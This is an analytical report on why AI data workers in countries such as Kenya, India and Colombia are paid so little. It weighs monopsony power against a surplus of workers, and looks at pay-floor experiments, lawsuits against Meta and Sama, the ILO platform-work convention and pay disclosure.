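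Quality can hardly explain why a Colombian would get $2 and a Filipino $7. Both had to pass an English test, and the Colombian also had to pass an oral one and do image-editing tasks. Local living standards don't explain it either, since Colombia has a higher minimum wage than the Philippines and nearly twice the income per head. Under Appen's stated policy of adjusting pay to the local minimum wage, the Colombian would be paid more.

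People in different places find different things funny, so Appen's client may have wanted reactions from particular countries. That could explain why Appen hired some people at $7 if others elsewhere would do the same work for $2. Each country would then be a separate market, with pay depending on how many suitable people there wanted the job.

Monopsony power is another possible reason. Suppose a buyer pays Indian workers about $2 an hour, and raising their pay by 10 per cent would attract only 4 per cent more of them. To get one more hour of work, the buyer has to raise pay for everyone already working there, so that hour adds about $7 to its costs. Hiring a Filipino at $7 an hour then costs the buyer no more, as long as enough people are available at that rate. Pay can therefore differ by a factor of three and a half even when the workers produce the same thing.

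A buyer can maintain such a pay gap only if workers in the lower-paid country can't take the better-paid version of the job. CrowdGen checks applicants' locations and says this is to prevent fraud. Yang (2026) reports in *An AI job boom?* that workers in China cannot use American platforms, which generally pay more, and risk a ban if they disguise their location.

Yang has interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia so far, and some of what they describe looks like companies using monopsony power. Companies want to keep experienced annotators, but many leave because the pay is so poor. To reduce turnover, companies have recruited people who are less likely to quit, for example through local government programmes for disabled people. Hiring workers with fewer alternatives lowers the elasticity of labour supply a company faces. Still, the adverts alone fit either account. Telling the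 two apart would require knowing how many people applied at each rate, which Appen doesn't publish.

Egyptian workers in Raymond and colleagues' focus groups thought that their nationality lowered both their pay and their visibility on platforms. The claim that a task paying $20 in Egypt pays $450 abroad implies a ratio of over 22 to one. CrowdGen's adverts also show pay differing by country, but by a ratio of only 3.5 to one. Egypt's income per head is about a twenty-fifth of America's, but Brinatti and colleagues estimate that an Egyptian freelancer would charge roughly half as much as an American. Data workers may face wider gaps than freelancers because the buyer sets the price country by country.

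Some recruiters say openly that pay depends partly on location. TELUS Digital's *AI Data Annotation Specialist* advert offers $6 to $18 an hour depending on experience, project and "geographic location". Localization Academy's *German Speaker*, a repost of an advert for people to train a chatbot in German, gives a range of $6 to $65 based on similar factors.

### Languages and expertise

Scale AI's platform Outlier recruits people for their language skills or degrees. Its advert *Fluent in Tamil?* offers people in India up to $5.50 an hour to write stories in Tamil, rank a model's answers and check their accuracy. According to the small print, rates vary with expertise, location and project needs. Other adverts offer quite different rates.

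| Advert | Hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Outlier, Telugu writers in India | up to $7.50 |
| Outlier, Gujarati voice tasks in India | up to $7.50 |
| Outlier, Vietnamese voice tasks in Vietnam | up to $11 |
| Outlier, Malay writers | up to $11 |
| Outlier, English speakers worldwide | up to $15 |
| Outlier, Mandarin speakers | up to $20 |
| Outlier, Hindi-speaking maths experts in India | $16.50 to $27.50 |
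| Outlier, Dutch speakers with scientific or technical knowledge | up to $30 |

Expertise makes a large difference to pay within one country and language. Outlier's *Remote AI Training for Hindi Writers* gives an average rate of $7.50, so the maths experts could earn 2.2 to 3.7 times as much as the writers. The maths experts' top rate is also close to that of the Dutch speakers, although the Netherlands is far richer than India.

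Expert work could pay more because few people have the expertise, because experts have better alternatives, or because an hour of their work improves a model more. In most adverts, all three reasons apply. For example, a lawyer who can bill clients $300 an hour won't train a chatbot for $15, and also knows things the model gets wrong.

Scale AI's *Bengali language Expert* (2026) states that over 270 million people speak Bengali, but most AI models barely understand its nuance, tone and emotional depth. If so, an hour of a Bengali writer's work should be unusually valuable, since a model gains most from data it lacks. Yet the pay is up to $7.50 an hour, the same as for Telugu and Gujarati. The low pay makes sense if the rate depends on how many fluent Indians are willing to work at that price. Scale's clients may care less about Bengali than the advert implies, because they expect to earn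 less from its speakers than from people who speak Mandarin or Dutch.

Pay can differ between platforms even when the language and the country are the same. Welo Data's *Translator Validator* offers experienced linguists in Kenya and Tanzania $3.75 an hour to compare two machine translations into Swahili and justify their choice in writing. RWS's *AI Data Specialist* offers $8 an hour in Kenya for evaluating and annotating Swahili material, and invites students, recent graduates and stay-at-home parents to apply. Welo Data's job asks for more experience but pays less than half as much. If Kenyan linguists could easily find and get the RWS job, Welo Data would struggle to hire any. Its project lasts only two weeks, so it may be relying on people who are between jobs or who haven't seen the RWS advert. The pay gap fits the monopsony explanation better than any explanation based on skill.

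The highest rates go to professionals. The job board AITraining.jobs lists a median of $180 an hour for medical and nursing roles at Handshake AI, against $37 at Invisible. In law, medicine and finance, rates for jobs in all countries range from $12 at Welo Data to $300 at Surge AI, a gap between platforms twice as wide as for jobs open to Americans. Some of this difference reflects where the platforms hire, so location affects professionals' pay too. Yang heard of specialist tasks that paid A$400 to A$800 an hour (very roughly $270 to $550), mostly for people in rich countries with doctorates or equivalent qualifications.

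These specialists are as hidden from the public as labellers are. Bianet calls professionals who earn $150 an hour or more for such work an "invisible workforce" and describes them as expendable despite their qualifications. Their high pay, like the pay at Mercor, counts against the recognition argument.

Casilli's side could reply that pay depends on whether the buyer recognises the skill. A medical licence or a doctorate shows the buyer that a specialist is skilled, but labellers have no equivalent proof that they are good at spotting a cyclist behind a van. This version of the argument better explains the gap between professionals and labellers. It fits poorly with the Swahili case, where the platform that asks for experience pays less, and it doesn't explain why CrowdGen would recognise a Filipino's skill but overlook a Colombian's in the same project.

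### Advertised and received pay

Almost all these figures are offered rates, and workers may receive much less. On the freelancing website that Brinatti and colleagues studied, workers were paid on average only about 2 per cent less than the rate on their profile. But recruiters' adverts often give the highest possible rate and guarantee no hours.

ovr.news' *Indian Workers Fuel AI Training* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in the Belgian newspaper La Libre, gives an extreme example. Mercor attracted Indian workers by advertising potential earnings of about $100 an hour. Rampreet, a 23-year-old computer science graduate who checked a model's mathematical answers for the company, earned roughly $280 a month. At the advertised rate, he would have made that in under three hours. The summary does not give his hours, so he may have had a much lower rate, very little work, or both.

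DataAnnotation advertises $20 an hour or more for speakers of Indian languages, about three times what Outlier pays for most of those languages. The same page lists more than $5 million in payments and more than 100,000 members, which works out to about $50 per member, or two and a half hours of work at $20. Both totals are minimums and may come from different dates, so the true average could be higher. But if it is anywhere near $50, most members have earned very little, whatever the hourly rate.

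Outlier says most of its experts work 5 to 10 hours a week, so a Tamil writer on the top rate would make $27.50 to $55 a week. Outlier pays less than the advertised rate for the initial stage of a project and for overtime, although bonuses add 7.5 per cent on average. A remote AI trainer named John told AlgorithmWatch, in *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that he earned less than the national minimum wage. His platform also paid less for training and overtime, and he once spent two hours preparing for a project that never started.

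According to Yang, Chinese platforms often pay only for work that passes a check against a set standard, so people can spend hours on tasks that earn them nothing. General annotators normally get A$6 (around $4) a day or less. Only a few people can get A$800 an hour, and only occasionally, so that hourly rate is not directly comparable with an ordinary annotator's daily income.

Job boards also exaggerate typical pay. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $50 an hour, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. Only 18 per cent of the jobs it lists are open worldwide, so somebody in Nairobi or Cairo could apply for few of them. The median counts each advert once, so a $300-an-hour job for one lawyer weighs as much as a $2-an-hour job for a thousand image taggers. Outsourcing firms that employ labellers in offices may not appear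 at all. The surveys that put routine pay at one or two dollars an hour are small and imperfect, but they are based on what workers said they earned.

### Whether specialist pay falls as more people join

If a surplus of workers explains low pay for labelling, specialist rates should also fall as more qualified people sign up, unless demand grows just as quickly. This would be a good test because a physician's knowledge is just as useful to a model when more physicians need work. But there seem to be no published data that track pay for one kind of specialist task over time.

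Outlier's Malay work offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of pay. AFP reported that Outlier listed work for experts in biology, Malay or Spanish-language coding at $30 to $50 an hour, while Outlier's advert for Malay writers offers at most $11. Pay could have fallen steeply, but AFP may have seen a job that required more qualifications or was open only to people in a richer country. Similarly, CrowdGen's rate in India halved if its $4 advert came before its $2 one, but the order isn't clear.

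Professionals' rates don't seem to have collapsed, even though laid-off workers and recent graduates with advanced degrees have been taking up the work. On platforms that keep their posted rates steady, an influx of workers would probably lead first to longer waits between tasks, as it did for Venezuelan annotators. Everyone Yang interviewed had been getting less work over time as AI improved, and the remaining tasks were harder and took longer. A specialist whose advertised rate has stayed at $100 could therefore be earning far less a month than a year ago.

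## What happens when pay floors, disclosure or organising are tried

People have tried to raise data workers' pay through minimum rates, press coverage, lawsuits and unions. Each explanation for low pay predicts a different result from these attempts, so the outcomes can help show which explanation is right.

If there is a surplus of workers and buyers compete for them, a pay floor should raise hourly pay and reduce the amount of work available, because buyers will drop the jobs that were worth paying for only at the old rate. If buyers have monopsony power, a moderate floor can raise both pay and employment, as in the earlier example with a sole buyer. If pay is low because the work is concealed, it should rise once workers and the public learn who the clients are and what they pay, even without a floor. The effect of organising is harder to predict. A union can win a raise if the work is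 worth more to the client than it costs, but it will struggle if the client can easily get the same work done elsewhere.

### A pay floor for freelancers

The best evidence on pay floors comes from a large online marketplace where employers post jobs and freelancers apply with an hourly rate. Horton (2017), in *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, randomly assigned nearly 160,000 job openings either no minimum wage (three-quarters of them) or a minimum of $2, $3 or $4 an hour. Freelancers who bid below the minimum had to raise their bid before they could apply. Neither freelancers nor employers knew about the experiment.

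The jobs closest to annotation were administrative ones such as data entry and web research. Without a pay floor, about half of these jobs paid less than $4 an hour.

| Minimum wage | Hourly pay of people hired | Hours worked per filled job |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | +15% | at least −15% |
| $3 | +25% | −20% to −25% |
| $4 | nearly +40% | about −20% |

With a minimum wage, employers still filled most of the jobs they would have filled without one. Among jobs that Horton expected to pay $5 an hour or less, they hired someone for 38 per cent of openings with no minimum and about 34 per cent with a $4 minimum.

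For the same group of low-paid jobs, each extra dollar on the minimum raised hourly pay by about 10 per cent, but cut hours per filled job by about 7 per cent and the share of jobs filled by about 2 per cent. These changes nearly cancel out, so employers spent roughly the same amount in total for fewer hours of work. The estimate of total spending is rough because Horton's averages give small jobs as much weight as large ones.

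The minimum also changed whom employers hired. Freelancers hired for administrative jobs with a $4 minimum had previously earned about 15 per cent more per hour than those hired without a minimum. If past pay reflects productivity, hiring faster workers explains about half of the fall in hours. Among the low-paid jobs, the American share of hires rose from 7 to 10 per cent, while the Bangladeshi share fell from 21 to 18 per cent. A uniform floor can therefore move some work away from the low-income countries whose workers it is meant to help.

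Pay rose partly because employers hired faster workers, but freelancers hired under the $4 minimum also earned more relative to the rates on their profiles. Their pay as a share of that rate was up to 25 percentage points higher than for those hired without a minimum. Some employers had evidently been paying less than they were willing to pay, which counts against the view that low pay simply reflects what the work is worth.

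The fall in hours does not rule out monopsony power. Under monopsony, a pay floor can increase hiring because higher pay attracts more applicants. The experiment could not produce this effect because freelancers discovered the minimum only after they had chosen a job, and the number of applicants stayed the same. Freelancers also proposed their own rates, whereas buyers usually set the price of labelling tasks.

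After the experiment, the marketplace announced a $3 minimum for all hourly jobs. Horton compared the weeks before and after it took effect with the same weeks a year earlier. Hourly pay rose by 10 to 15 per cent and hours per filled job fell by about 6 per cent. Freelancers who had been bidding less than $3 raised their bids and kept applying about as often, but became much less likely to get a job.

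Employers filled a larger share of openings under the new minimum, as the monopsony explanation predicts. But they also seem to have posted fewer low-paid jobs, and Horton (2025), the published version of the paper, reports a large drop in openings that the minimum would have affected. The higher share may therefore reflect which jobs disappeared. The result is closer to what a competitive market with surplus workers would produce.

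AI models could not do most of this work at the time. Employers facing a minimum wage today could switch to a model instead of a faster freelancer, so hours might fall more. A better test for data work would be to advertise higher rates for all labelling tasks in some languages but not others, then count applicants and hours. If buyers have monopsony power, the better-paid languages should attract more workers without a large drop in hours.

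### Whether higher pay buys better labels

Buyers might raise pay voluntarily if it got them better data. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested whether a bonus for accuracy improves image labelling. They randomly gave each of 307 annotators clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard to follow, and paid either a flat £4.50 or £4.50 plus the £3 bonus.

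Annotators with clear rules were 14 per cent more accurate than those with a vague standard, while a bonus improved accuracy by only 3 per cent. The group with both clear rules and a bonus was the most accurate, at about 87 per cent, but also the slowest. They took 3.4 seconds per image, 32 per cent longer than the group with a vague standard and no bonus.

If everyone in a group earned the bonus, the buyer would pay two-thirds more for labels that were 3 per cent more accurate. Laux and colleagues conclude that improving working conditions benefits AI developers, but their results support this much more strongly for instructions than for pay. Even if everyone in the best group had earned the bonus, their hourly pay would have been only about 26 per cent higher than the fastest group's, because they worked more slowly.

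These results suggest that buyers can keep pay low without losing much accuracy. They also cast doubt on some developers' complaint that data workers are lazy, since similar workers did much better with clear instructions.

But a one-off bonus can show only whether people try harder. A higher regular wage might also attract more careful annotators or persuade experienced ones to stay. The experiment could not detect either effect because it compared randomly assigned groups on a single task. A vendor could test for both by raising the base rate at some of its sites for a year and comparing turnover and error rates there with those at its other sites.

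### Lawsuits and Meta's exit from Kenya

Workers in Kenya have gone furthest in publicly challenging their conditions. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Motaung's claims included human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. A month later, lawyers for Meta and Sama asked the court to stop him speaking to the press, and about 80 non-profit organisations publicly supported him.

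In January 2023 Meta and Sama ended the moderation work, and about 200 people lost their jobs. More than 180 moderators sued in March, alleging that they had been unfairly dismissed and that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire former Sama workers. The court ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators while the case continued, and mediation failed later that year. SOMO's *Kenya* reports that a media investigation found Meta's moderation work had moved to Ghana.

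By then, workers across the industry were making similar demands. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reported on people who had moderated content for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT. Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigned for annotators as well as moderators, but there seem to be no published examples of it winning better contracts or higher pay.

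Sama stopped doing content moderation and focused on annotation, including work for Meta. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers and the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa reported that Sama's annotators had to watch intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, some of it showing people in the bathroom. On 31 March Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation, according to HapaKenya (2026). Meta ended its contract with Sama in April, and Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people.

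The order of these events is well established, but the reasons for them are not:

| | Status |
|---|---|
| Meta gave Sama formal notice, and the redundancies followed | Sama's own statement, reported in TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi* |
| The contract ended less than two months after the workers' accounts appeared | BBC report cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) |
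| Sama failed to meet Meta's standards | Meta's stated reason, as quoted by the news-summary site The Slop |
| Meta was retreating from the investigation | speculation, as HapaKenya makes clear |
| The 2023 redundancies were retaliation for a petition about working conditions | alleged by the moderators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre |

Neither Meta nor Sama has said whether the smart-glasses project was the one that ended, as Tech-ish points out. Sama said only that a significant number of the 1,108 people worked on the cancelled contract, so others may have lost their jobs because the Nairobi office could not survive without Meta's business. Sama is now winding down, which it blames on lawsuits.

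None of the reasons given for Meta's exit concerned wages. The lawsuits and press reports were mostly about trauma, privacy and dismissal, so the events in Kenya don't show what would happen if workers demanded much higher pay.

A client might worry more about legal liability than about wages, given the amounts at stake. Thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Doubling the pay of 1,108 people who earn $200 a month would cost about $2.7 million a year. Courts often award far less than claimants seek, but even a tenth of that claim would cover the raise for a year.

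These events show how quickly a client can withdraw work, which weakens the position of anyone who tries to bargain. Google's break with Appen may be another example. Client power and a surplus of workers could each explain these exits, and it would help to know where the work went and at what price. If Meta moved it to people who cost less, labour costs probably played a part, but if the new contractor costs as much as Sama did, Meta's reasons were more likely to be legal risk, publicity or quality.

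### Suing the client

Kenyan courts have ruled that workers can sue the client as well as the vendor, which strengthens their bargaining position. Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In February 2023 a judge kept Meta in Motaung's case, partly because it offered its products and earned advertising revenue in Kenya. In the dismissal case another judge described Meta as the moderators' "true employer", in part because they worked in Facebook's own software. The Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeal in both cases in September 2024.

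These rulings settle where workers can sue but not whether Meta owes them anything. In February 2026 the employment court postponed a further ruling in the dismissal case, which delayed the trial.

*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a separate case in which victims of online hate accuse Meta of spreading incitement during Ethiopia's civil war. The High Court accepted the case because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the victims filed it. A client that has already left Kenya might use that reasoning to argue that Kenyan courts can't hear new claims, although it would still be selling advertising there.

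Parliament may change the law through the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024, which the government's allies introduced two months after the Court of Appeal's ruling. SOMO, which campaigns against corporate power, quotes a clause that would make the outsourcing firm answer any claim its employees bring over their contracts, and interprets it to mean that workers could sue Sama but not Meta. The Data Labelers Association opposes the bill, and its president, Joan Kinyua, spoke against it in August 2025, according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*.

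Supporters say the clause extends workers' rights. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, said it would fully recognise remote and outsourced workers as employees, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The clause could give home-based labellers the rights of employees but still leave them with no claim against anyone except the vendor. Sama's liquidation shows that such a claim might be worth little, because a vendor that loses its main client may have no money left to pay compensation.

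President William Ruto told a public meeting in December 2024 that "we have changed the law" so that nobody would take Sama to court again. He said Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. Meta has denied lobbying for the bill.

Ruto was wrong about the law. Kipruto (2026), in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, reported in July 2026 that the bill was still before the National Assembly. In June the High Court had dismissed a challenge by 36 digital workers as premature because the bill was not yet law. Mzalendo's page tracking the bill, *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), records no presidential assent. It is easy to think the outsourcing clause has passed because Mzalendo also lists a different bill with the same name, which Ruto signed on 11 December 2024. Until the clause becomes law, the court rulings stand and workers can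 still sue foreign clients in Kenya.

If the clause became law, researchers could partly test whether client liability affects pay. Clients would face less risk in Kenya, so they might send more work there, and competition for annotators could raise pay. But clients would also have less reason to check how vendors treat people, which could lower it. Researchers would need Kenyan contract prices, headcounts and wages from before and after the change, and the same figures for a country such as Uganda.

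### The ILO convention

The ILO's convention on platform work sets a pay floor only for employees, and only if their country has a minimum wage that applies to them (the text refers to the minimum wage, "if any"). Kenya's minimum wages do not cover data workers, so ratifying the convention would not by itself give a Kenyan labeller a pay floor.

Other requirements might do more for platform workers' effective hourly pay. States that ratify the treaty would have to ensure that workers receive their full pay on time, with clear information about deductions. Workers could ask for a written explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect their work, and for a review when a platform withholds money or closes their account. These rules would help the Kenyans who lost their Remotasks accounts in 2024 and say that Scale AI never paid what it owed. But the treaty doesn't define which hours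 count towards the minimum wage, so a platform might comply while paying nothing for time spent searching for tasks.

The treaty probably does not cover people who work in an outsourcing firm's office. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work the treaty addresses, but the treaty mentions neither data work nor outsourcing firms. It defines a digital labour platform as an organisation that arranges paid work through digital technology, "using automated decision-making systems". An outsourcing firm whose managers assign the work and set the targets probably falls outside that definition.

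A vendor would count as an intermediary if it supplied workers to a platform through a chain of subcontractors, as Clickworker does for Microsoft's UHRS. Lawyers could argue that Meta's software is also a platform if it distributes posts to moderators automatically, with Sama as the intermediary. Governments would then have to divide responsibility for pay and conditions between Meta and Sama, which is close to the opposite of the Kenyan bill.

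The treaty also favours the law of the country where people work. That protects a Kenyan worker from having to rely on American law, but any pay floor would differ from country to country. Buyers could still move tasks to wherever the floor is lowest, which they couldn't do on Horton's marketplace once the $3 minimum applied to everyone.

The treaty is not yet in force, so it cannot have affected pay yet. Comparing countries that ratify it with similar ones that don't could later show whether it raises platform workers' earnings. Researchers would have to measure hours worked as well as hourly rates, since platforms might respond by offering fewer tasks in countries with stricter rules.

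### Living-pay benchmarks and disclosure

A buyer can set a pay floor without waiting for a government. WageIndicator's Living Tariff is one possible benchmark, although few of the Kenyans in its survey earned that much. Anthropic's requirement that suppliers pay at least $16 an hour is simpler, because it is the same wherever the worker lives.

A uniform rate of $16 removes most of the savings from hiring in Kenya. Horton's results suggest that some of the work would then go to more experienced people or to richer countries. If Anthropic's suppliers still hire Kenyans for routine annotation at $16, the work must be worth at least that much to the company, and Kenyans doing similar work for other buyers at $1.50 are probably earning far less than their work is worth. If the suppliers hire only in rich countries, the rule has raised the average wage without raising pay in Kenya. To show which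 has happened, Anthropic would have to publish where the work is done and how many hours it buys in each place.

Tattle, the Indian group that paid its contributors about ten times the usual rate, went beyond a living wage. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe how it tried to work out a just reward for people who used their own experience of online abuse to write and label data, including what rights they should have over the dataset afterwards. Such rights could give contributors a share of the value when other companies reuse the data, which a higher hourly rate would not.

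Campaigners also want more disclosure to workers and the public. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that supports tech workers in court, called for investigations into the companies involved and tighter rules for outsourcing firms. The ILO convention would require platforms to explain pay and deductions to workers, but not to reveal what the client pays. It would also require governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. A labeller earning $1.40 on a $12.50 contract could therefore receive all the information the convention requires without learning the contract price.

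The price OpenAI paid for annotation in Kenya has been public since 2023, and pay there seems to have barely moved. This is only weak evidence against the idea that secrecy keeps pay low, because one published contract doesn't help a worker judge the next offer. A platform could test the idea better by showing half of its workers the client's price for each task and what other buyers pay for similar ones. If those workers refused more of the low offers and buyers responded by paying more, secrecy would be part of the reason pay is low. If they accepted the same offers as everyone else, they probably had no better options.
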